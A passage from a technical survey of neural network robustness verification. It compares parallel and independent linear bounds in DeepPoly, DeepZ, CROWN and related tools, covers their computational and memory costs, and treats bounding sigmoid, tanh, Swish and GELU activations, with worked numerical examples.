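DeepPoly also computes a range for each output, but the proof would fail if it relied on those ranges. Back-substitution gives [1, 5.5] for x₁₁ and [0, 2] for x₁₂, so the ranges only guarantee that x₁₁ − x₁₂ is at least 1 − 2 = −1.

Tighter bounds would not help, because the two ends involved are already exact. The output x₁₁ can reach 1 and x₁₂ can reach 2, but not for the same input, since x₁₁ is 1 only when x₁₀ is 0, and x₁₂ is 2 only when x₁₀ is 2. Comparing the ranges treats x₁₀ as if it could be 0 and 2 at once, which is the dependency problem of interval arithmetic at the last layer. In the single expression, x₁₀ has coefficient 1 − 1 = 0, so it drops out before the verifier has to approximate it.

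In *LinSyn*, Paulsen and Wang (2022) describe the robustness check as a comparison of separate ranges, where the correct class's lower bound must exceed every other class's upper bound. Their small example network fails this check.

The same loss can occur between hidden layers, when terms such as a and −0.5a reach the same neuron. Brix and Noll note that Neurify's code combines such terms before bounding them, although the Neurify paper doesn't describe this.

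### The same network with parallel bounds

With parallel lines, the upper bounds on x₅ and x₆ stay the same, but the lower bounds become 0.5x₃ and 0.5x₄. The lower bound on x₇ is then

x₇ ≥ 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ = x₁ ≥ −1.

The range of x₇ is now [−1, 3], so the neuron counts as unstable even though its true value is never negative. It needs lines of its own, with slope 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75:

0.75x₇ ≤ x₉ ≤ 0.75(x₇ + 1).

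The difference between the outputs is still x₉ + 1, so

x₁₁ − x₁₂ ≥ 0.75x₇ + 1 ≥ 0.75x₁ + 1 ≥ 0.25.

This also proves the property, but by a much smaller margin. If we reduce the constant in x₁₁ from 1 to 0.5, every bound on the difference falls by 0.5. DeepPoly's lower bound becomes 0.5 and the parallel one becomes −0.25. The property is still true, but back-substitution with parallel lines can no longer prove it.

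| Quantity | True range | DeepPoly's independent bounds | Parallel bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ and x₄ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₇ | [0, 2] | [0, 3] | [−1, 3] |
| x₈ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₁₁ | [1, 5] | [1, 5.5] | [−0.25, 5.5] |
| x₁₂ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| x₁₁ − x₁₂ | [1, 3] | [1, 4] | [0.25, 4] |
| x₁₁ − x₁₂ with the constant cut to 0.5 | [0.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 3.5] | [−0.25, 3.5] |

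DeepZ reaches the same parallel result by working forwards. With x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂ as the first noise variables, the rule in the DeepZ paper by Singh and colleagues gives x₅ = 0.5x₃ + 0.5 + 0.5e₃ and x₆ = 0.5x₄ + 0.5 + 0.5e₄. Their sum is

x₇ = e₁ + 1 + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄,

which has the range [−1, 3]. The third unstable ReLU adds e₅, and the difference between the outputs comes to

2.125 + 0.75e₁ + 0.375e₃ + 0.375e₄ + 0.375e₅.

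Setting every noise variable to −1 gives 0.25, and setting them all to 1 gives 4. On a small MNIST network, Singh and colleagues likewise found that DeepZ and Fast-Lin were equally precise.

DeepPoly's advantage in this example depends on how it breaks ties. CROWN and Debona use lower slope 1 in a tie, so their lower bound on x₇ is x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁, which goes down to −2. Since the range of x₇ is then [−2, 3], they choose slope 1 again. Their lower bound on the difference is 2x₁ + 1, whose minimum is −1, which is worse than the bound from parallel lines. Any small negative bias on x₃ and x₄ would break the tie, and all three rules would choose slope 0. The example therefore shows the benefit of a well-chosen lower slope, which independent bounds allow but do not guarantee.

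### How looseness compounds

The parallel calculation shows how an error in one layer causes more error in the next. The lower and upper formulas for x₇ are x₁ and x₁ + 2, so the gap between them is 2 for every input, half from x₅ and half from x₆. If the verifier could prove that x₇ is never negative, it would set x₉ = x₇ and the gap would stay at 2.

Because the computed range goes down to −1, the verifier instead multiplies both formulas by 0.75. This shrinks the inherited gap to 1.5, but the neuron's own lines are 0.75 apart, which brings the total gap to 2.25. The difference between the outputs lies between 0.75x₁ + 1 and 0.75x₁ + 3.25.

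The explicit formulas that Weng and colleagues derive for Fast-Lin give a general version of this sum. The gap between the final upper and lower formulas is the total, over all unstable neurons, of

|coefficient of the neuron's output| × u|l|/(u − l).

Here the coefficients are 1 for x₉ and 0.75 for each of x₅ and x₆, and the neurons' own gaps are 0.75, 1 and 1, so the sum is again 2.25. A stable neuron adds nothing to the sum. A loose early range can therefore increase the sum by making a later neuron unstable, which adds a term, or by widening the range of a neuron that is already unstable, which makes its term larger. If the range of x₇ were [−2, 3] instead of [−1, 3], its own gap would be 1.2 instead of 0.75.

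Only part of this error affects the bound that the proof needs. The formula 0.75x₁ + 1 is smallest at x₁ = −1, where the true x₇ is 0 and the lower line for x₉ is exact. The loss of 0.75 there comes entirely from the lower lines for x₅ and x₆. The extra error from treating x₇ as unstable appears in the upper formula, which is 2.5 at x₁ = −1 but would be 2 if x₉ were set equal to x₇.

With independent bounds, the gap varies from input to input. DeepPoly's formulas for x₇ are 0 and x₁ + 2, which are 1 apart at x₁ = −1 and 3 apart at x₁ = 1. The average gap over the input region is 2, the same as for the parallel lines. DeepPoly gets the better result because its gap is smallest near the inputs that determine the margin.

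Each later layer starts from the ranges that the earlier ones produced, so an error can grow over many layers. Brix and Noll conclude that tight bounds are especially important in deep networks.

### Concretising before the inputs

A simple interval calculation would have prevented the instability in the parallel version. The values x₅ and x₆ are ReLU outputs, so neither is negative and their sum x₇ is at least 0. The parallel lines allow a negative sum because 0.5x₃ and 0.5x₄ can both go below zero.

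The verifier can concretise at any layer, and going further back doesn't always give a tighter bound. The table shows the bounds on x₇ with parallel lines when the verifier stops at each layer and substitutes that layer's ranges.

| Where substitution stops | Lower bound on x₇ | Upper bound on x₇ |
|---|---|---|
| x₅ and x₆ | 0 | 4 |
| x₃ and x₄ | −2 | 4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | −1 | 3 |

*On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu et al., 2022) describes this as a trade-off. Every substitution through a ReLU layer loosens the formula, but the verifier can then evaluate it over a more exact set of values. The ranges for x₃ and x₄ allow both neurons to equal 2 at once, which no input can produce. Substituting back to the inputs excludes that case.

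Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) introduced GPUPoly, a verifier built on DeepPoly's bounds, in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. GPUPoly computes candidate bounds at every layer on the way back and keeps the best lower bound and the best upper bound. For x₇, it would combine the lower bound of 0 from the first row with the upper bound of 3 from the last.

Correcting the range of x₇ does not by itself fix the final bound. With x₇ known to be at least 0, x₉ equals x₇ and the difference between the outputs is x₇ + 1. If the verifier carries this back to the inputs through the parallel lines, the lower bound is x₁ + 1, which can be as low as 0. That is worse than the bound of 0.25 before the correction, because the line 0.75x₇ passed on only three quarters of the error in x₇. If the verifier instead stops at x₇ and uses the corrected range, the lower bound is 1.

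A parallel-line verifier that keeps the best candidate would therefore match DeepPoly's lower bound here and also prove the harder version with the smaller constant. The shortcut works because x₇ adds two ReLU outputs with positive weights. For x₈, which subtracts one output from the other, intervals give [−2, 2], the same bounds as both sets of lines.

### Errors that the lower slope cannot fix

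The largest value x₇ can take is 2, but both kinds of bounds give 3. The upper bound on x₇ uses only the upper lines for x₅ and x₆, so no choice of lower slope can improve it.

Zelazny and colleagues trace the error to adding the two lines. The upper line for x₅ touches the ReLU when x₃ is −2 or 2, which happens only at the corners (−1, −1) and (1, 1) of the input region. At both corners x₄ is 0, where the upper line for x₆ is too high by 1. At the other two corners, the line for x₆ touches its ReLU and the line for x₅ is too high by 1. The sum of the lines, x₁ + 2, is at least 1 too high everywhere, so x₁ + 1 would also be a valid upper bound.

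*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of looseness. Geometric loss arises when the verifier encloses the possible inputs to a layer in a set that is too large, and functional loss arises when it bounds the ReLUs loosely over that set. The extra 1 in the bound on x₇ is a geometric loss, because the verifier allows x₃ and x₄ to take any pair of values in a square with sides of length 4. The pairs that inputs can produce form a diamond with half that area, where |x₃| + |x₄| is at most 2. Over the square, x₅ + x₆ reaches 4 at the corner (2, 2), so the constant in the bound 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2 cannot be lower. Over the diamond, it could be 1. The method in the 2026 paper keeps the exact shape, whereas α-CROWN encloses it in a box.

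Zelazny and colleagues keep the lines and correct the constants. At each layer, their method, DeepMIP, uses a mixed-integer solver, which can treat ReLUs exactly, to find the smallest error of the summed lines. It then subtracts that error from the upper bound. When the example is extended with a third input and a third neuron in each hidden layer, this reduces the upper bound on the output from 6.6 to 6. They tested a variant that needs less computation because it calls the solver only at the first layer. On 3,829 robustness questions about four MNIST networks, this variant proved robustness in 2,378 cases, compared with 1,087 for their implementation of α-CROWN, but took about 5.6 times as long.

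## How the choice affects computation

Parallel bounds take less computation than independent ones. Their upper and lower formulas share coefficients, which a verifier can compute in one pass from the inputs to the output. Independent bounds need two sets of coefficients and, to stay tight, a separate backward pass from every layer.

### One set of coefficients instead of two

With parallel lines, back-substitution multiplies an unstable neuron's coefficient by the same slope s whichever line it uses. Only the constant differs, so the upper and lower formulas have the same coefficients at every layer. Zhang and colleagues note that Fast-Lin's two matrices of input coefficients are identical for this reason.

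The neuron x₈ = x₅ − x₆ in DeepPoly's example network shows the difference. With parallel lines, its bounds are

0.5x₃ − 0.5x₄ − 1 ≤ x₈ ≤ 0.5x₃ − 0.5x₄ + 1,

which is one row of coefficients and two constants. DeepPoly's lines give

−0.5x₄ − 1 ≤ x₈ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1,

which is two different rows. Most of the work in back-substitution is multiplying such rows by weight matrices, so a second set of rows roughly doubles it. On two large networks, CROWN took between 1.7 and 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin.

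Equal slopes also let the verifier reuse work from one layer to the next. Let W_k be the weight matrix of layer k, and let D_k be a diagonal matrix holding the slope of each neuron in that layer: s if the neuron is unstable, 1 if it is always active and 0 if it is always inactive. The coefficients that express layer k's sums in terms of the network's inputs are then

P_k = W_k D_{k−1} W_{k−1} ⋯ D_1 W_1 = W_k D_{k−1} P_{k−1}.

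The verifier already has P_{k−1} from the previous layer, so it needs only one more matrix product. This doesn't work with independent slopes because the slope at a neuron can differ from one later neuron to the next, so there is no single D.

### The zonotope form

P_k gives the slopes of the final formulas but not the distance between them. A verifier could find that distance by passing the constants forward with interval arithmetic, but because of the dependency problem, errors that arrive along two paths would not cancel. A zonotope gives each error its own noise variable, so contributions from the same error can cancel when the paths meet.

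DeepZ works forwards through the network as follows.

1. Write each input as its central value plus its radius times a noise variable between −1 and 1.
2. For a weighted sum, add the expressions term by term. This step is exact.
3. To get a neuron's range [l, u], take the constant and add or subtract the sum of the absolute values of the other coefficients.
4. If the neuron is always active, keep its expression. If it is always inactive, replace the expression with zero.
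5. If the neuron is unstable, replace its input x with y = s·x + m + m·e, where e is a new noise variable and m = u|l|/(2(u − l)).

In the last step, e = −1 gives the lower line s·x, and e = 1 gives the upper line s·(x − l).

In DeepPoly's example network, e₁ and e₂ stand for the inputs, and e₃ to e₆ are the new noise variables from x₅, x₆, x₉ and x₁₀. The two outputs are

x₁₁ = 2.625 + 0.75e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.625e₃ + 0.125e₄ + 0.375e₅ + 0.5e₆

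x₁₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂ + 0.25e₃ − 0.25e₄ + 0.5e₆.

Subtracting the second expression from the first removes e₂ and e₆ and reduces the coefficient of e₃. The coefficient of e₄ grows because it has opposite signs in the two expressions. The smallest possible difference is 0.25, as before, whereas the outputs' separate ranges would give a lower bound of only −2.25.

With a zonotope, the verifier computes all the outputs once and can then check any margin with a subtraction.

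The drawback is that later layers have to carry every noise variable created so far. A network with 784 inputs and 3,000 unstable neurons can end up with 3,784 coefficients for each output. Singh and colleagues write in the DeepZ paper that the number of noise variables determines how much computation their analysis takes. A larger ε makes more neurons unstable, which slows DeepZ down. On one convolutional architecture, the average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds as ε went from 0.1 to 0.3.

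### Why independent bounds go backwards

A zonotope can hold only parallel bounds, so a forward pass with independent bounds would have to store a lower and an upper formula for each neuron and combine them according to the signs of the weights. The result is sound, but it loses cancellation.

Brix and Noll show this with a version of their a − 0.5a example. Let l₁ ≤ f₁ ≤ u₁, let f₂ = −½f₁, and let f₃ = f₁ + f₂. A forward pass with two formulas gives

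l₁ − ½u₁ ≤ f₃ ≤ u₁ − ½l₁.

But f₃ is just ½f₁, so it lies between ½l₁ and ½u₁.

Suppose f₁ is the neuron x₅ from DeepPoly's network, with 0 ≤ x₅ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1 and x₃ between −2 and 2. The range of f₃ then depends on the method:

- Two independent formulas passed forwards give [−1, 2].
- A zonotope passed forwards gives [−0.5, 1].
- Independent lines with back-substitution give [0, 1], which is exact.

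Here, passing independent bounds forwards gives a worse result than passing parallel ones. The forward pass uses the upper line for x₅ on one path and the lower line on the other. Back-substitution adds the two coefficients, 1 and −½, before choosing one line for the sum.

The sum depends on which later neuron the verifier is bounding, so a method with independent slopes needs a new backward pass for each neuron whose range it needs to find. Brix and Noll write that Neurify can combine the paths during its forward pass. Debona's decoupled formulas are harder to store, so Debona traces the paths back to the inputs each time.

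The library auto_LiRPA, on which α,β-CROWN is built, can propagate bounds forward or backward. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), which introduced the library, gives an example in which the backward pass produces tighter bounds than both the forward pass and interval bounds, even when it reuses the neuron ranges from the forward pass. The paper's tool comparison lists Fast-Lin, which uses equal slopes, as a backward method, so equal slopes allow a forward pass but don't require one.

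### Counting matrix products

Suppose a network has ten N by N weight matrices. The first layer's ranges come directly from its weights. To bound layer k by back-substitution, the verifier multiplies by the k − 1 weight matrices before it. Over all ten layers, parallel lines require 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 matrix products. Independent lines require 90 because the upper and lower coefficients differ, so the verifier computes them separately.

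A forward pass that tracks only the input coefficients needs nine products. A zonotope also requires multiplying the coefficients of its older noise variables. The newest ones need only scaling, because each still belongs to a single neuron. If a fraction p of the neurons in each layer is unstable, the total is 9 + 36p.

| Method | 10 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, input coefficients only | 9 | 19 |
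| Forward, zonotope, 10% of neurons unstable | about 13 | about 36 |
| Forward, zonotope, all neurons unstable | 45 | 190 |
| Backward, parallel lines | 45 | 190 |
| Backward, independent lines | 90 | 380 |

The zonotope's advantage therefore comes from stable neurons. If every neuron is unstable, a zonotope needs as many products as back-substitution with parallel lines. In tests by DeepZ's designers, DeepZ was up to 2.5 times as fast as Fast-Lin. The method may not explain the whole difference, because DeepZ's core is written in C and Fast-Lin uses the Python library NumPy.

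These counts treat the output layer as N neurons wide. A ten-class classifier has nine margins to check, so the last backward pass takes little computation, and nearly all the computation goes into finding the ranges of hidden neurons. Li and colleagues write that a backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, which is true of a single pass once the ranges are known. But Müller and colleagues say that DeepPoly's back-substitution takes more computation than backpropagation because it starts from every layer, and hidden layers usually have far more neurons than the output layer.

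### What the published estimates count

The published costs of these methods look very different, partly because the papers use different symbols and units.

| Source | Method | Stated order of cost | Symbol for layers | Symbol for layer size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brix and Noll | Neurify | n · max s_i | n | s_i |
| Brix and Noll | Debona | n² · max s_i | n | s_i |
| Zhang and colleagues | CROWN | m²n³ | m | n |
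| Müller and colleagues | DeepPoly | n²N³ | n | N |
| Müller and colleagues | Interval arithmetic | LN² | L | N |

For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, the formulas give 100,000 for Debona and 100 billion for CROWN. This millionfold ratio overstates how much less computation Debona needs. The product n · max s_i is roughly the number of neurons in the network, so each of Brix and Noll's "steps" must cover a neuron's whole formula, which can have a thousand terms.

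Carrying one neuron's formula back through a fully connected layer of N neurons takes about N² multiplications. If we count each of Debona's steps as N² multiplications, its total becomes n²N³, the same as DeepPoly's and CROWN's. Neurify's total becomes nN³, which matches a forward pass that tracks only the input coefficients and leaves out the work of tracking separate errors.

For each neuron, DeepPoly's back-substitution through L layers of at most n_max neurons takes on the order of n_max²·L multiplications. Multiplying by the number of neurons, at most n_max·L, gives the whole-network figure of n_max³·L².

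All these estimates leave out constant factors, so they don't show the doubling from 45 to 90 products. They also assume that the verifier carries every neuron back to the inputs, which is often unnecessary.

### Substituting for fewer neurons

Once the verifier has proved that a neuron is stable, tightening the neuron's range further would not improve its bounds, so the verifier can stop. GPUPoly uses this to carry fewer rows backwards.

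GPUPoly first runs interval arithmetic through the whole network. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, this takes about 20 matrix-vector products, or roughly 2% of the work of a single matrix-matrix product. It then goes through the ReLU layers in order. At each one, it copies the rows of the neurons that might still be unstable into a smaller matrix and substitutes only those. It rechecks the ranges as it works back through the network and drops any row whose neuron turns out to be stable. Before moving to the next ReLU layer, it uses the improved ranges to update the intervals of later layers.

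According to Müller and colleagues, this shortcut gives the same result as the full DeepPoly analysis. In the worst case, no neuron drops out early and the running time is about the same as without it. On a poster about GPUPoly, Müller and colleagues report no gain over DeepPoly on networks trained with projected gradient descent, a method that trains on adversarial examples. A likely reason is that intervals are too loose on these networks to prove many neurons stable.

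A verifier can save more computation by using looser ranges. CROWN-IBP, for example, uses intervals for the hidden layers and goes backwards only from the output. The loss of precision depends on how the network was trained. On a normally trained MNIST network, Müller and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP proved robustness for none of 9,844 images, while GPUPoly proved it for 7,291. On a network trained with CROWN-IBP, CROWN-IBP proved robustness for 9,332 of 9,820 images and GPUPoly for 9,338.

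In branch and bound, the verifier can also reuse bounds it has already computed. Each subproblem produces linear constraints on the inputs as a by-product. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses these constraints to remove parts of the input region that are impossible in that subproblem, which tightens the ranges of all neurons with little extra computation.

### Back-substitution on GPUs

Graphics processors (GPUs) are very fast at multiplying large matrices. Neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other, so a verifier can stack their coefficients as the rows of a matrix and propagate them all back through the network together.

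In convolutional networks, most entries of that matrix are zero because each neuron's formula contains only the neurons in a small window of the layer before it. According to Müller and colleagues, if this window is w neurons wide, its width one layer further back is (w − 1) × stride + filter width, where the stride is the distance the filter moves between neighbouring neurons. With 3-by-3 filters and a stride of 1, the width goes from 1 to 3, 5 and 7. After three layers, the window covers 49 positions, about 5% of a 32-by-32 layer.

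GPUPoly stores only the coefficients in this window, in a small dense matrix. According to Müller and colleagues, implementations based on standard matrix multiplication ran out of memory at around 170,000 neurons, whereas GPUPoly verified a residual network with nearly a million. If the matrix is still too large for the GPU, GPUPoly processes its rows in batches.

GPUPoly also protects its proofs against rounding errors. Müller and colleagues say that CROWN-IBP lacks this protection. GPUPoly replaces each coefficient with a small interval and rounds the ends outwards, which doubles the memory needed and more than doubles the number of operations. Even so, it ran at least 190 times as fast as the CPU version of DeepPoly.

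Parallel bounds can also be computed on GPUs. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, combined Neurify's equal-slope bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. They measured how much of the input region violates a property, which requires examining the whole search tree rather than stopping at the first counterexample. They estimate that a network with five inputs could require 20,480 checks. Run one after another at five seconds each, these would take about 28 hours. Their method checks all the subproblems at the same level of the tree at the same time.

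*Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes a zonotope verifier that uses only matrix operations. Its zonotopes have additional constraints, so finding their exact bounds would require solving two linear programs for each dimension. Solving these programs would limit what a GPU can speed up, so the verifier uses an approximation. On a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, refining the input region reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652. But the longest iteration took 303 milliseconds instead of 119, and the average total time rose from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds.

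Some recent methods require more computation per bound. The method in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* keeps the backward pass but also computes a matrix WᵀΛW for each layer, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of adjustable numbers. This takes another full matrix product for a fully connected layer. For a convolutional layer, most entries of WᵀΛW are zero, and the implementation computes only the nonzero ones.

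*Fit-LRP* (2026) instead computes the final linear bound exactly, using linear programming on a CPU. On some of the hardest safety problems for control systems, this can be faster than branch and bound on a GPU because it leaves far fewer subproblems to check. The method has no GPU support yet.

### Memory

For large networks, memory can become the limit before running time does. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, calculate that the weights between 4,096 inputs and 262,144 hidden neurons take up about 4 GB. The coefficient matrices need additional memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of dividing the work between two GPUs, both built on auto_LiRPA.

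The first method splits both the weights and the coefficient matrices, which cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 GB per GPU. Computing the ranges of neurons inside the split layers would take a lot of communication between GPUs, so the method uses intervals for these neurons instead. On a network from the verification competition with two layers of 256 neurons, the bounds were the same as before, apart from rounding. With four layers, the lower bound changed by up to 5.6, and with six, by up to 792. The bounds are still sound, but bounds that loose are unlikely to prove anything.

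The second method splits only the stored weights. Each GPU assembles a layer's full weight matrix just before using it and deletes it afterwards. The bounds are identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide networks. The saving is smaller because each GPU still holds the full coefficient matrices. Parallel bounds would reduce the memory these matrices take up, since they need one coefficient matrix where CROWN needs two.

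When the verifier tunes its lower slopes during branch and bound, the slopes take up more memory than the weights or the coefficients. The verifier stores a separate slope for every combination of neuron, output being bounded and subproblem in the batch. In one test with 4,096 subproblems at a time, the slopes took up about 1.5 GB, while the network's weights took up 1.5 MB. Splitting the weights saved no memory in that test and added about 4 MB of overhead. Methods with fixed slopes, including Fast-Lin and the original CROWN, don't need to store these slopes because they can calculate each one from the neuron's range. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name splitting the slopes across GPUs as the next step.

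## Choosing the lines for sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling

A ReLU has one best upper line, so only the slope of the lower line is left to choose, but curved activation functions such as the sigmoid require choosing both lines. Neurons with these functions are also never stable, so their lines add some error unless l equals u. A poor rule for choosing the lines therefore adds avoidable error at every neuron in the network.

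The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises from 0 to 1. Tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is a stretched and shifted copy of the sigmoid, since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, so examples with one carry over to the other. Both curves are S-shaped, convex (getting steeper) for negative inputs and concave (flattening out) for positive ones.

### Chords and tangents

A chord joins the two ends of the graph on [l, u], and a tangent touches the graph at one point. A convex curve lies below its chord and above its tangents, and a concave curve does the opposite. This settles the ranges on one side of zero:

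- If l is at least 0, the chord is a valid lower line and the tangent at any point of the range is a valid upper line.
- If u is at most 0, the chord is a valid upper line and any such tangent is a valid lower line.

When the range contains zero, a chord or tangent may cross the curve. For this case, Zhang and colleagues start CROWN's upper line at the left end of the graph and let it touch the curve at a point d ≥ 0, which has to satisfy

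(σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l) = σ′(d).

This line is the steepest of all the lines from the left end to another point on the curve, so the curve never rises above it. If d is greater than u, the steepest line within the range is the chord, and CROWN uses that. CROWN builds the lower line the same way from the right end, touching the curve at some d ≤ 0.

No simple formula gives d, so CROWN finds it by binary search. *Certified but Private* keeps this search out of its zero-knowledge proofs, where it would be slow. The prover finds the lines beforehand and then proves four inequalities, each at a single point, which together show that the lines are valid over the whole range.

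In DeepPoly, Singh and colleagues avoid the search by using two slopes, the chord's slope λ and the smaller of the slopes at the two endpoints, λ′ = min(σ′(l), σ′(u)).

- The lower line passes through the left end of the graph, with slope λ if l is positive and λ′ otherwise.
- The upper line passes through the right end, with slope λ if u is at most 0 and λ′ otherwise.

When the range contains zero, both lines are parallel, with slope λ′. They are valid because an S-shaped curve is flattest at one end of the range, so a line that starts on the curve at l with slope λ′ never climbs faster than the curve.

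DeepZ's lines must always be parallel, so it uses the slope λ′ for both on every range. Its lines therefore differ from DeepPoly's only when the range doesn't contain zero. On [1, 3], DeepZ's lines are 0.131 apart. DeepPoly replaces the lower line with the chord, which halves the average gap to 0.066. CROWN's rule doesn't specify where the upper tangent touches the curve, and a tangent at the midpoint gives an average gap of 0.039.

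In the DeepZ paper, Singh and colleagues prove that their lines enclose the smallest possible area, but only among parallel pairs whose output range is exactly [σ(l), σ(u)]. That condition forces the lower line through the left end of the graph and the upper line through the right end. The area is then

(σ(u) − σ(l) − slope · (u − l)) · (u − l),

which shrinks as the slope rises, and λ′ is the largest slope that keeps both lines valid. If the lines may go beyond the output range, much narrower pairs exist.

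### Two parallel pairs on [−2, 2]

On [−2, 2] the sigmoid goes from 0.119 to 0.881, and its slope at both ends is 0.105. DeepPoly and DeepZ both give

0.105z + 0.329 ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.105z + 0.671,

a vertical gap of 0.342. CROWN's upper line touches the curve at about z = 0.917 and its lower line at about −0.917. Both have slope 0.204:

0.204z + 0.473 ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.204z + 0.527.

The gap is now 0.055, less than a sixth as wide as before. Both pairs are parallel, so DeepPoly's pair is looser because of its poor slope, not because its lines are parallel.

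Independent slopes could not reduce the area any further on this range. CROWN's upper line meets the curve at −2 and 0.917, so any other valid upper line must be at least as high at both points, and therefore at 0, which lies between them and is the midpoint of the range. The area under a straight line is its height at the midpoint times the width of the range, so no other valid upper line can enclose less area. By symmetry, the same is true of the lower line.

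However, CROWN's lines go outside the true output range, reaching 0.065 at z = −2 and 0.935 at z = 2. DeepPoly's lines give the exact range, [0.119, 0.881], so they are better when the verifier needs only the range of σ(z). CROWN's steeper lines help when z also reaches the output by another path, such as a connection that skips the activation function. Suppose the output is σ(z) − 0.2z, whose true maximum is 0.531. CROWN's lines give an upper bound of 0.535 and DeepPoly's give 0.861, because DeepPoly's slope of 0.105 cancels only about half of the 0.2z.

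### A range where the best slopes differ

On [−1, 3] the sigmoid is no longer symmetric about the midpoint. Its slope is 0.197 at the left end and 0.045 at the right, and DeepPoly has to use the smaller slope for both lines. CROWN's upper line touches the curve at about z = 0.488 and has slope 0.236. Its lower line would touch at about −1.27, which is outside the range, so CROWN uses the chord instead, with slope 0.171.

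| Lines on [−1, 3] | Lower slope | Upper slope | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly and DeepZ | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.503 | 0.503 |
| CROWN | 0.171 | 0.236 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| Narrowest parallel pair | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Smallest area | 0.171 | 0.197 | 0.120 | 0.172 |

CROWN's average gap is about a quarter of DeepPoly's, but a well-chosen parallel pair has a slightly smaller one. CROWN's upper line must start on the curve at the left end, so it reaches 1.21 at z = 3, although a sigmoid never exceeds 1. The area is smallest when the lower line is the chord and the upper line is the tangent at the midpoint, z = 1. These lines have different slopes, but their average gap is only 3% smaller than that of the best parallel pair.

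### What "tightest" means

For S-shaped functions, VeriNet, a verifier by Henriksen and Lomuscio, chooses the lines that enclose the smallest area. Xiao and colleagues call such lines "neuron-wise tightest", because the area is minimized for one neuron at a time. They compared VeriNet with DeepCert, whose lines enclose a larger area. On MNIST, VeriNet certified the larger radius in 78% of cases. But on a six-layer sigmoid network, it certified an average pixel change of only 0.0302, compared with 0.0360 for DeepCert.

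Their own tool, Ti-Lin, starts from the neuron's value on the unperturbed input. If that value is positive and the tangent there is valid, Ti-Lin uses the tangent as the upper line. If the value is negative, it tries the tangent as the lower line. One of the two lines is then exact at the unperturbed input's value, which in later layers may not be the midpoint of the neuron's range. On the six-layer network, Ti-Lin certified 0.0365. Across all the sigmoid, tanh and arctan networks, its gain over the better of the other two tools was below 2%, and each figure is an average over at most ten images.

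Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, found that each neuron-wise measure of tightness works best only on certain networks. They proposed a third, network-wise definition, under which lines are tightest if no other choice gives a better bound on the network's output. They reported certified radii up to 251.28% larger than those of earlier methods.

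Xiao and colleagues explain that the guarantee of this tool, Newise, holds for monotone networks, such as those without negative weights. In such a network, an output is largest when every neuron's input is at the top of its range, so an upper line that is exact at u adds no error to the output's upper bound. DeepPoly's upper line is also exact at u and its lower line is exact at l, so the pair gives the exact range of each output in these networks, despite the large area between the lines.

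Most trained networks have weights of both signs. On these, Ti-Lin certified larger radii than Newise in 94% of comparisons, by up to 63.70%. Newise certified larger radii on several sigmoid networks when every pixel could change independently, and in one case Ti-Lin's radius was 8% smaller.

### Lines for other activation functions

The rules for S-shaped functions do not fit newer activation functions such as Swish, defined as z · σ(z), and GELU, used in the GPT models. Both dip below zero for negative inputs and then rise almost like a ReLU. GELU is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave elsewhere.

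The library auto_LiRPA can bound such a function by splitting it into simpler operations. For Swish on [−1.5, 5.5], it first bounds the sigmoid and then the product of z and the sigmoid. Paulsen and Wang report the result as

−0.15z − 0.495 ≤ Swish(z) ≤ 0.825z + 0.96.

The lower line slopes downwards although the function rises over most of the range. At z = 5.5 the line is at −1.32, while Swish is about 5.48. The second step treats the two factors as nearly unrelated, although both come from z, so the dependency problem recurs inside a single neuron.

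Their tool, LinSyn, bounds the function as a whole and needs only its definition. For an upper line, it proceeds as follows.

1. Evaluate the function at evenly spaced points in the range.
2. Use linear programming to find the line with the least area under it that is on or above the function at those points.
3. Estimate with a local optimiser how far the function rises above the line between the points, and move the line up by that amount plus a small safety margin.
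4. Check the line with dReal, a solver that can prove inequalities between nonlinear functions. If the check fails, raise the line by 10^(−6) and try again.

Paulsen and Wang's example finds an upper line for the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], using samples at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. The linear program gives 0.204z + 0.511. (The paper prints 0.104z + 0.649, which passes below the sample at 1.5.) The sigmoid rises above this line by up to 0.016, so LinSyn has to raise the line to about 0.204z + 0.527. The raised line has a height of 0.782 at the midpoint of the interval. The best possible upper line by area is the tangent at the midpoint, which has a height of 0.777 there. LinSyn's lines are therefore "tight" by the neuron-wise standard, but only approximately. Paulsen and Wang write that minimising the width of the network's output range would be ideal but impractical, because it involves every neuron.

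They compared LinSyn's lines with auto_LiRPA's on image classifiers and on LSTMs, a type of network that processes text word by word.

| Network | Certified by auto_LiRPA | Certified by LinSyn | Time, auto_LiRPA | Time, LinSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 34% | 76% | 15 s | 796 s |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 72% | 359 s | 814 s |
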